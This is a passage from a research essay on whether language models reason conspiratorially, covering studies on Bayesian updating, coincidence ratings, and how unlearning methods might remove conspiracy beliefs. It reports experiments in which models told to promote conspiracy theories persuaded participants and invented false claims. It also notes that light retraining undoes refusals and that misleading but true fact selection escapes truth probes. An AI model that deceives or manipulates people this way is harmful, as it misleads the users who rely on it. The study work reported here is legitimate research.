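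Suppose this distrustful person's trust in the media was 0.3 whether or not Diana was alive. The footage lowers that trust to 0.11. For someone equally distrustful who gave Diana's survival a probability of only 0.1, trust would fall only to 0.28. So believing one conspiracy theory can make a person more distrustful when contrary evidence arrives, and the extra distrust protects other theories. A network with a hub requires this influence of a claim on distrust, which a common cause alone does not provide.

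Resistance to evidence isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Gershman (2019) argues that it can follow from rational updating if believers start out confident in the central belief and can explain contrary evidence by adjusting other assumptions. Poth and Dolega argue that the irrationality appears in the long run, when a believer's assumptions never settle into a stable, well-confirmed set.

### Coherence with Bayes' theorem

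To find out whether models update their beliefs consistently at all, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the probabilities that a model gives to related pieces of text. In one example, the speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The two quantities to compare are

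expected update = log [P(evidence given Austen) / P(evidence given Shakespeare)],

observed update = log (odds of Austen after the evidence) − log (odds of Austen before it).

Bayes' theorem requires them to be equal. Imran and colleagues calculated both for 6,460 combinations of alternatives, evidence and preceding conversation, and used the correlation between them as each model's score. Scores rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen2.5 about a hundred times larger. All the models were text predictors not yet fine-tuned into assistants, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters.

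Every model changed its probabilities too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the updates were on average 0.46 times the expected size on a logarithmic scale, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 16 multiplied them by about 3.6. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable as text than the names.

None of the topics was a conspiracy theory, and a model with a conspiratorial worldview could still score highly. The score measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so both people who read NASA's rebuttal would get a perfect score.

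The expected updates would be more informative than the score. An experimenter could check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a denial from NASA after "the landings were faked" than after "the landings were real", and whether the difference changes when the model plays a conspiracy theorist. But the probability might be higher after the first sentence only because articles about the hoax usually mention a denial, as the text-association account would predict. The experimenter should therefore also measure whether reading a denial raises the probability the model assigns to the hoax.

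Newer work suggests that fine-tuned models favour what they already believe. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning with general rules that have exceptions, where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. One version of Gemma 4 seemed to have almost no bias, but reversing the order of the questions raised its bias score from about zero to 0.26.

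In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict after several rounds of evidence. Stronger evidence had more effect, as it should, but the order in which strong and weak evidence arrived also mattered. Under Bayes' theorem, order should make no difference when the evidence is otherwise the same. These order effects would help preserve a conspiracy belief, but they would equally help preserve a true belief, such as the belief that the Moon landings happened.

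### Coincidences

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, studied the other half of the conspiratorial style, reading meaning into coincidences. They recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and ran nine models 100 times on each task.

The conspiracy task has two scenarios. In one, you are up for promotion. The day before the meeting, the number of emails between your boss and a coworker jumps, and you then don't get the promotion. In the other, the families of all three local construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. Participants rated to what extent the events might be connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labelled "uncertain".

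Mai and colleagues also gave four of the models two altered versions. In one, the promotion decision came before the emails, and the pricing decisions came before the visits. In the other, records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay.

| | Ambiguous scenarios | Evidence against a connection | Direct evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
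| People | 4.34 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 4.14 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.44 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.58 | 2.67 | 6.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.12 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 5.54 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 5.89 | 2.60 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.94 | 2.62 | 6.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.24 | 2.55 | 6.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.46 | – | – |

The models' ratings averaged 5.37, about 24% higher than people's. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap to 11%. The high ratings fit Corso and colleagues' finding of mild agreement with statements that there are no coincidences.

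Mai and colleagues count any average significantly above 4 as an illusion because the scenarios contain no decisive evidence, but evidence can make a connection more likely than not without being decisive. Suppose a coworker influences one in five such decisions, and a sudden jump in emails is eight times as likely when the coworker is involved as when they aren't. The odds of a connection are then 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67, and the best answer on the scale is 5, "somewhat likely". Similarly, a competition authority would be interested in three competitors who raised their prices after their families stayed in the same place.

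The question also covers connections that involve no plot. If the coworker got the promotion instead of you, the coworker is connected to your not getting it, even if nobody schemed. Story writers also seldom mention details that don't matter, so a model that has learned this will treat the emails as relevant, and a rating of 6 may be a good guess about the story.

Comparing the models' ratings with people's is more useful than comparing them with 4, although it doesn't show which ratings are right. Ratings of 6.24 and 6.46 seem too high for what the scenarios contain. The results on the altered versions are reassuring, since evidence against a connection lowered all four models' ratings to about 2.6. A self-sealing reasoner would have explained away the order of events, perhaps by suspecting that somebody had falsified the dates.

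The other two tasks tested whether models see patterns unrelated to plots. In one, participants read about the behaviour of two groups of animals and then chose a teammate from one of them. The share of good deeds was the same in both groups, but one group had twice as many descriptions. People chose from the group with fewer descriptions 46% of the time, and models did so 15% of the time. The other task was similar but involved investing in one of two companies.

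If one general tendency to see patterns explained the results of all three tasks, the models that favoured the larger group most should also have given the highest conspiracy ratings. Across the nine models, the correlation between favouring the larger group and conspiracy ratings was 0.36 for the animals and −0.08 for the companies. Nine models are too few to rule out a relation, but these correlations provide little evidence of a shared cause.

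### Steering away from the inference

Mai and colleagues then tried to reduce these inferences by steering three of the models with features from sparse autoencoders. They first ran each model with and without a reminder to list alternative explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides, avoid overconfidence and acknowledge uncertainty. With the reminder, features for analytical reasoning became more active and features for details of the story became less active. They picked the ten features that had changed most and added their directions to the activations, each in proportion to how much that feature had changed.

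| Model | Rating before steering | Rating after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.94 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.12 | 4.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 4.14 | 3.80 |

Answer quality fell by about 5%. The result shows that a small set of features can affect how readily a model infers a hidden connection, even when the prompt stays the same.

Steering may just have made the models hedge, because the features came from a reminder to acknowledge uncertainty and the middle of the scale is labelled "uncertain". The result therefore doesn't show that these features represent a conspiracy mindset. Repeating the steering on the scenarios with direct evidence would help to settle this. If ratings there also fell towards 4, the steering would be adding doubt regardless of the evidence.

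A better test of the common-cause account would be to steer the model with the same features and then ask it whether the Moon landings were faked and whether vaccines contain microchips. If its belief in these claims fell along with the ratings, that would suggest that the same features affect both how the model treats coincidences and which claims it accepts.

### Motivated reasoning

People sometimes weigh evidence in a way that favors the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Self-sealing reasoning differs in that it can come from a strong prior belief without any wish that the belief be true. The two are hard for an observer to tell apart, and a believer may do both.

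Dash and colleagues (2025) reported that models given personas with traits such as a political affiliation or gender showed motivated reasoning, as people do. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models also do this without a persona. They repeated four political studies, with 8,558 human participants in total, on ten models from five companies.

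In one of the original studies, people read about a US energy law. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation afterwards moved closer to their party's position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and instructions, and checked whether the conditions that raised support among people also raised it in the models.

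The rankings mostly didn't match. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The highest value for any model in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were below 0.35. The models were also less consistent than people. In the two studies that asked for ratings of the arguments, people's opinions closely followed how strong they found the arguments (0.79 and 0.90), while the figures for models ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four studies.

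At first sight, this fits the common-cause account, with the persona supplying the motive. A model without a persona has no party affiliation to defend when it is warned that it will have to justify one.

However, in one study Pate and colleagues gave some of the models demographic personas, and those models still didn't reproduce the human pattern. This result conflicts with Dash and colleagues' findings. Personas may distort how models judge some kinds of evidence without making them respond to cues about motives. None of Pate and colleagues' topics was a conspiracy theory, and a persona defined by distrust might have a stronger effect than one defined by age and party.

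### Rewriting conspiracy passages

Researchers can also look for conspiratorial reasoning in the text models write. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) collected 1,974 passages from conspiracy articles and labelled them for six traits adapted from a handbook by the cognitive scientists Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook.

| Trait | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| Contradictory | Accepts ideas that cannot all be true |
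| Overriding suspicion | Distrusts any official account |
| Nefarious intent | Assumes that the plotters mean harm |
| Persecuted victim | Presents believers as both victims and heroes |
| Immune to evidence | Treats counter-evidence as part of the plot |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Treats chance events as deliberate |

Suspicion and nefarious intent were the most common labels. Contradiction made up only 1.6% of the labels, and the two annotators hardly ever agreed on where it occurred. The handbook's example of contradiction is believing both of the rival theories about Diana's death, but surveys by van Prooijen and colleagues cast doubt on that pattern.

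Bates and colleagues asked six models to rewrite 50 conspiracy passages to "sound more journalistic". For comparison, they also used 50 claims on similar topics that fact-checkers had found to be false. The models complied without objection for 40.3% of the conspiracy passages and 19.7% of the fact-checked claims. In other cases, they refused, or questioned the text while still engaging with it.

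The gap between the two refusal rates varied widely by model. DeepSeek-R1 refused 2% of the conspiracy passages and 48% of the fact-checked claims, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 44% of the passages and 48% of the claims. When Bates and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole collection, it refused about one passage in ten. Only two traits, nefarious intent and immunity to evidence, made a refusal significantly more likely.

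Bates and colleagues conclude that models recognise particular false claims better than they resist conspiratorial reasoning. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the conspiracy passages were 80 to 120 words long while the fact-checked claims were a single sentence, and the models may have seen the fact-checks in training.

Rewriting is also weak evidence of belief. An editor can polish a pamphlet without accepting its claims, and a faithful rewrite has to keep the original argument. The models were never asked whether the passage was true, whether they would defend it, or what followed from it. A refusal doesn't show disbelief either, since developers decide much of what a model refuses. Bates and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 identified the traits in passages about equally well, but that Claude refused to rewrite far more often. What a model recognises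 is therefore partly separate from what it will write.

A more telling test would be to give the model new evidence against the passage after the rewrite and check whether it dismisses that evidence as part of the plot. If it dismissed only evidence against that plot, it would probably be continuing the text. If it also gave less weight to evidence about unrelated events, the passage would have changed how it reasons, at least for that conversation.

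### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Models can argue for conspiracy theories as well as rewrite them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model. They randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

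The first three studies used GPT-4o: a version with its safeguards removed, the standard version, and the standard version instructed to use only accurate arguments. Another language model with web access fact-checked the claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
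| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, GPT-4o was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as against one, though arguing against one more often produced very large changes in belief. The instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory as told. In many of these, it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

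The effect on other beliefs is relevant to the dispute about people. In the first study, changing someone's belief in one theory also shifted their belief in theories the conversation hadn't covered, in the same direction. The study randomly assigned which side the model argued, so it is closer to an intervention than any survey is. But the analysis was exploratory, and the effect could have spread through distrust of the authorities, without any direct link between the theories.

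The most informative result about models is the drop in false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. The instruction gave GPT-4o no new facts about chemtrails or 9/11, so the model must already have had some way of telling which of its arguments were false. It made about as many checkable claims per conversation as before (12.0 compared with 12.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. After the conversations in which GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second copy of the model also rebutted the first copy's false claims.

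So a model can argue fluently for a conspiracy theory while distinguishing, at least roughly, the true supporting claims from the false ones. This agrees with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that playing a character hardly changes which claims a model represents as true. The evidence is indirect, because Costello and colleagues measured what the model wrote, not its activations. GPT-4o may have been selecting claims that sound well documented, which is close to selecting true ones but not the same.

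A fourth study explicitly allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence. Three of them usually promoted a theory when told to.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false. The differences between models probably reflect how each developer trained its model to respond when a user asks it to mislead, since Gemini 3 Pro is unlikely to have had so much less information about these theories than GPT-5.2. So how readily a model promotes conspiracy theories is a poor measure of whether it believes them.

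However, accuracy doesn't remove conspiratorial reasoning. When GPT-4o followed instructions to promote the theory using only accurate arguments, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. It did this largely by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims together to imply a false conclusion. A truth probe applied to each sentence would flag few errors in such an argument, because the error is in how the facts are connected.

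## What each account implies for unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. For a conspiracy theory such as the Moon hoax, developers might want the model to stop endorsing the theory, so that it no longer tells users that NASA faked the landings. They might want it to stop reasoning from the theory, so that it no longer uses the claim that the old footage was faked as a reason to doubt footage of a new mission. Or they might want to remove its knowledge of the theory, so that it can't describe what believers claim.

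Most unlearning research aims to remove knowledge, because it deals mainly with private data, copyrighted books and dangerous technical information, where the harm comes from the model having the information. With conspiracy theories, the harm comes mostly from the model endorsing them, and removing knowledge of them can also do harm.

### Why a model should still know the theories

A model can know a theory well without promoting it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories that Costello and colleagues told it to promote, which it couldn't have done without knowing what they claimed. A model can also use this knowledge to correct false beliefs. After GPT-4o without safeguards had persuaded people of a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims lowered their belief by 19.2 points on a 100-point scale, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

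Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether models can also debunk theories that are only days old. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people, and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. The participants, who all held conspiratorial views of the event, either talked to a model that tried to change their minds, talked to a model about an unrelated topic, or read a list of facts. Debunking lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points out of 100 in both experiments compared with the unrelated conversation. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by about 6 points.

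When the model discussed the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nobody knew anything about the gunman. The share of its sentences that used facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about long-established theories. It urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources more often. A model that had lost its knowledge of the Moon hoax would probably have to argue similarly.

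This doesn't prove that the knowledge must be stored in the model's parameters. The experimenters put the facts and the circulating claims in the prompt, and they could do the same for the Moon hoax. But someone who brings up the hoax in an ordinary conversation is unlikely to supply a fair summary of the evidence against it.

### How the main methods work

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls unlearning successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Developers can achieve this directly by filtering the training data. They train a classifier to find the unwanted documents, delete them and train a new model on the rest. Retraining an existing model often costs too much, so filtering mainly suits models that haven't been trained yet.

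Filtering the training data could target a model's endorsement of conspiracy theories and spare its knowledge of them, by dropping believers' websites and keeping articles that describe and rebut the theories. However, this would do little to help researchers determine which account is right. A model could learn links between claims, a conspiracist character and associations between words from believers' pages, so all three accounts predict that removing those pages would help.

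The other methods change a model after training. They usually start from a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and often use a retain set with examples of what it should keep.

**Training against chosen outputs.** Ordinary training lowers the loss L, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Combined with ordinary training on the retain set, it minimises

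J(θ) = L(retain set; θ) − L(forget set; θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Nothing limits how far the second term can go. Making an unwanted sentence ten times less likely improves J by the same amount whether its probability was one in ten or one in a billion, so training can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the sentence. Negative preference optimisation is more stable because it lowers the probability of the unwanted text relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

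The choice of examples determines what unlearning removes. To stop a model from endorsing a conspiracy theory, the forget set should contain statements of the theory in the assistant's own voice, and the retain set should contain descriptions and rebuttals of it. A forget set of everything that mentions the theory would target the model's knowledge of it.

**Disrupting internal representations.** *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method of this kind, representation misdirection, which also uses two terms. One disturbs the model's activations on unwanted text, and the other keeps its activations on harmless text close to their original values. Applying this method to all text about the Moon hoax would probably impair the model's ability to rebut the theory as well as to promote it.

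To subtract a task vector, developers fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted material, record how much each parameter changed, and subtract those changes from the original model's parameters.

**Editing single facts.** Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, explain the usual approach, which treats one layer as a lookup table:

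1. Find a layer that helps to store the fact.
2. Record the list of numbers k that this layer receives when the model reads about the subject.
3. Find an output v that would make the model give the new answer.
4. Change the layer's weights W by an amount Δ so that (W + Δ)k = v.

Some editors add the condition that Δ must have no effect on the inputs for a stored set of other facts.

### Whether removing one claim weakens others

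Under the network account, removing a central claim should weaken the claims that depend on it. Research on editing shows that changes reach related facts, but often the wrong ones. Changing an athlete's team, for example, should also change facts that depend on the team, but not the athlete's nationality. Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

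*SUIT* (2025) reports even less success with facts that follow logically from the edit. After 100 edits about well-known subjects, three methods got between 19% and 26% of these facts right. On the benchmark's measure of how well a method preserves other facts, two methods scored 100% and the third scored 7%.

If belief in vaccine microchips fell after an edit to the Moon hoax, the drop might just be an unintended side effect. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier findings that unwanted changes are more likely for facts whose embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text) are similar to those of the edited fact. Researchers have linked wanted changes to similar gradients, meaning that training on either fact would move the model's parameters in similar directions. Neither kind of similarity requires one fact to be a reason for believing the other.

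*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov et al., 2025) measured such damage after unlearning. It tested versions of Llama 3 8B from which eight methods had removed dangerous biological knowledge, using 352,961 questions on Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from that knowledge. Accuracy fell most near the target and, for nearly every method, recovered with distance. The pattern differed between methods, but the two methods also tested on other models produced nearly the same pattern there, which suggests that the spread depends more on the method than on the model. A test of the network account should therefore use several methods and look for effects common to all of them.

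Debunking is a rough parallel in people, since it weakens one belief and lets researchers measure others. Two months after the attempt on Trump, a second gunman was caught on his property. Participants who had received the model's debunking after the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, debunking had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this effect was no longer significant after Costello, Rabb and colleagues adjusted for which participants had returned. So the evidence that debunking carries over to other beliefs is weak, and reduced distrust could explain any carry-over.

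### Whether a model can rebuild a removed claim

If claims support each other, a model might still deduce a removed claim from those that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact so thoroughly that nobody can deduce it from the facts the model retains.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found that ordinary unlearning often leaves related facts from which the removed fact can be inferred. For example, it may remove the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leave the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei and colleagues removed 200 real-world facts from each of two small models, using five methods in various settings. They had another language model judge how easily each removed fact could be inferred from the related facts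 that remained. Taking those related facts into account lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half of them.

The obvious remedy is to remove the supporting facts as well, but this can remove too much. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove as few as possible. Suppose a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings either from their having the same father or from their having the same mother. Each route needs two facts, so removing one fact from each route blocks both. Their method picks the set of facts C that minimises

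sum of u(t) over the facts t in C,

on the condition that C contains at least one fact from every route. Here u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.6 on the father's side and 0.8 and 0.7 on the mother's, the method removes the facts with 0.6 and 0.7.

They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The table gives the results for negative preference optimisation with a retain set. "Routes weakened" is a score from 0 to 1 for how much confidence the model lost in the supporting routes. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

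| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: routes weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B: routes weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and the smallest set that blocks the routes | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing only the target left much of its support in place, and removing all the support damaged a lot of other knowledge. Removing the smallest set was a reasonable compromise, though much less thorough on Gemma. The score measures how much the routes weakened, not how often anyone recovered the fact. It also fell as the list of targets grew. On Qwen3.5-27B, it averaged 0.99 across five methods for 50 targets and 0.73 for 200, partly because the search may have missed more of the routes to the additional targets. Someone trying to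 delete hundreds of conspiracy claims one by one could expect a similar problem.

How much a model seems to have forgotten also depends on how it is questioned. Qian and colleagues compared direct questions with questions that required six kinds of reasoning. After they subtracted a task vector from Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell by 63.5% on questions that linked facts in a chain but by only 27.6% on those that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Recovery techniques that supplied no new information about the forgotten facts brought some of them back.

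These results show that models can connect facts well enough to rebuild a missing one. But most of those connections are close to deductions, and nobody can deduce that NASA faked the Moon landings from the claim that vaccines contain microchips. A model that had unlearned the Moon hoax claim might still produce it if asked what a distrustful person would say about the landings. This would be better evidence that the claims have a common cause than that they are linked to each other.

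### Removing the character instead of the claims

If the common-cause account is right, deleting claims one at a time leaves their source intact, so developers should instead target that source, whether it is a character or a general distrust.

The figures in the worked example show what this could achieve. If training cut the probability of a believer from 0.1 to 0.02, the probability of both claims would fall from 0.125 to

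0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065.

But a prompt could still bring out the character. If the speaker endorsed the Moon hoax, the probability that the speaker is a believer would rise to 0.016 / 0.065 = 0.25. The probability of the microchip claim would rise to 0.23, which is less than half the original 0.53 but far from zero.

Nobody appears to have tried removing a conspiracist character from a model. The closest evidence is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, in which subtracting the direction for a "toxic persona" suppressed harmful behaviour on many subjects at once. Developers could also try task vectors. They would train a copy of a model to speak as a believer in a few theories, subtract the resulting weight changes from the original, and check whether the original also became less likely to endorse theories that were not in the training data.

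Removing the character completely would have drawbacks. A novelist may want the model to write a convincing conspiracy theorist, and a model that can predict what a believer will say next is probably better at responding to that believer. For most purposes, stopping the assistant from adopting the character unasked would be enough.

### Whether unlearning follows wording

The text-association account predicts that the effects of unlearning will spread between claims that are worded similarly or appear together in text. Some evidence that seems to favour a belief network fits this account equally well. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) counted people and things as connected if they appeared together in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about US senators. Before unlearning, models answered questions more accurately when the people and things named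 in them were better connected, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51.

After training that replaced specific answers with generic ones, the correlations were still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. But after gradient ascent they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the best-connected facts tended to be damaged most. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share parameters with many others, and that gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. Because the study defines connections as joint mentions, the results can't show whether the model links the facts themselves or only the words.

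Yoon and colleagues separated subject from wording more directly. They took models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, made them forget ten of the authors, and then lightly trained them on harmless text. This text contained either other facts about the forgotten authors or questions asking for the names of different authors, in the same form as the unlearned questions. The questions restored the forgotten names much more than the facts did. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers and affected the names less.

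When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names were much harder to restore. Training a model to refuse certain questions was less durable than unlearning, so an assistant that declines to discuss the Moon hoax may need only a little further training to start promoting it. Rinberg and colleagues also found that performance on questions about the unlearned topics fell much less when the questions were phrased differently from the original test.

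These findings are about what current methods remove, and may not reflect how a model stores its beliefs. A method can suppress a sentence without changing the underlying belief. In practice, this means including many wordings of a conspiracy theory in the forget set and testing the model with new ones.

### Real conspiracies

Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. In the Watergate scandal, people working for Richard Nixon's re-election broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972, and the White House tried to cover up its involvement. An accurate account includes secret payments, lying officials and destroyed evidence, as many false theories do. When Costello and colleagues fact-checked the theories their participants named, they classified 91% as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between.

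How unlearning might damage knowledge of Watergate depends on the account:

- If claims form a network, Watergate may be one of the supports for false theories, because it shows that a government can run a secret plot. Blocking every route to a false theory could then mean removing a true fact. Wang and colleagues' method would tend to spare Watergate, since it prefers to remove facts the model is less sure of, but it would still remove it if no other fact blocked the route.
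- If distrust drives the claims, reducing it enough could make a model too ready to accept official denials, including Nixon's.
- If the claims are associations between words, a method that suppresses talk of cover-ups would affect true and false accounts alike.

Removing knowledge of Watergate would also make a model worse at debunking conspiracy theories. Believers often cite real conspiracies, and falsely denying them would give believers a reason to distrust all of the model's other answers.

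### A test on conspiracy claims

No published study appears to have applied unlearning to conspiracy theories. An experiment could start with a model that has not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant, because assistants already reject the claim that the Moon landings were faked, which leaves little endorsement for unlearning to remove. The experimenters would count how often the model affirms each conspiracy claim after neutral openings and after openings written by a believer. They would then train the model against endorsements of the Moon hoax, phrased in many ways, and repeat the counts.

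| Claim measured afterwards | Network account | Common-cause account | Text-association account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines contain microchips, worded unlike the Moon hoax | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| The White House covered up its part in Watergate | Falls if linked to the hoax | Little change | Falls if worded like the hoax |
| A film crew faked a storm, worded like the Moon hoax | Little change | Little change | Falls |
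| Capital cities | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The predictions in the common-cause column depend on the training changing only the model's belief in the Moon claim. To check this, the experimenters should measure the model's general distrust before and after training. They should also weaken the believer character in a second copy of the model. If the common-cause account is right, belief in the Moon and microchip claims should then fall together, including in wordings and languages that the training didn't use. If belief in Watergate also fell, the training would have removed too much.

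For each claim, the experimenters should measure endorsement, reasoning and knowledge separately. They could ask the model whether the claim is true, set it a task whose answer depends on the claim, and ask it to explain what believers say and why they are wrong. The best result for the Moon hoax would be a large fall in endorsement and in reasoning from the claim, with no loss of knowledge about it.

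Last, the experimenters would test what brings the hoax back by lightly training separate copies of the model on texts that endorse the microchip claim, texts that endorse the false claim that flu vaccines give people the flu, and meaningless filler. The filler is necessary because Yoon and colleagues found that, for Harry Potter trivia, it restored forgotten answers about as well as text on the same subject. They also found that an earlier benchmark had exaggerated the importance of subject matter by giving some texts more training steps than others. The experimenters should therefore train every copy for the same number of steps and test it after each one.

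If the microchip texts restored belief in the Moon hoax more than the flu texts did, the cause could still be a believer character, so the experimenters should repeat this step on the copy in which they weakened that character. If the microchip texts still had the larger effect and the character stayed weak, direct links between the claims would be the more likely explanation.
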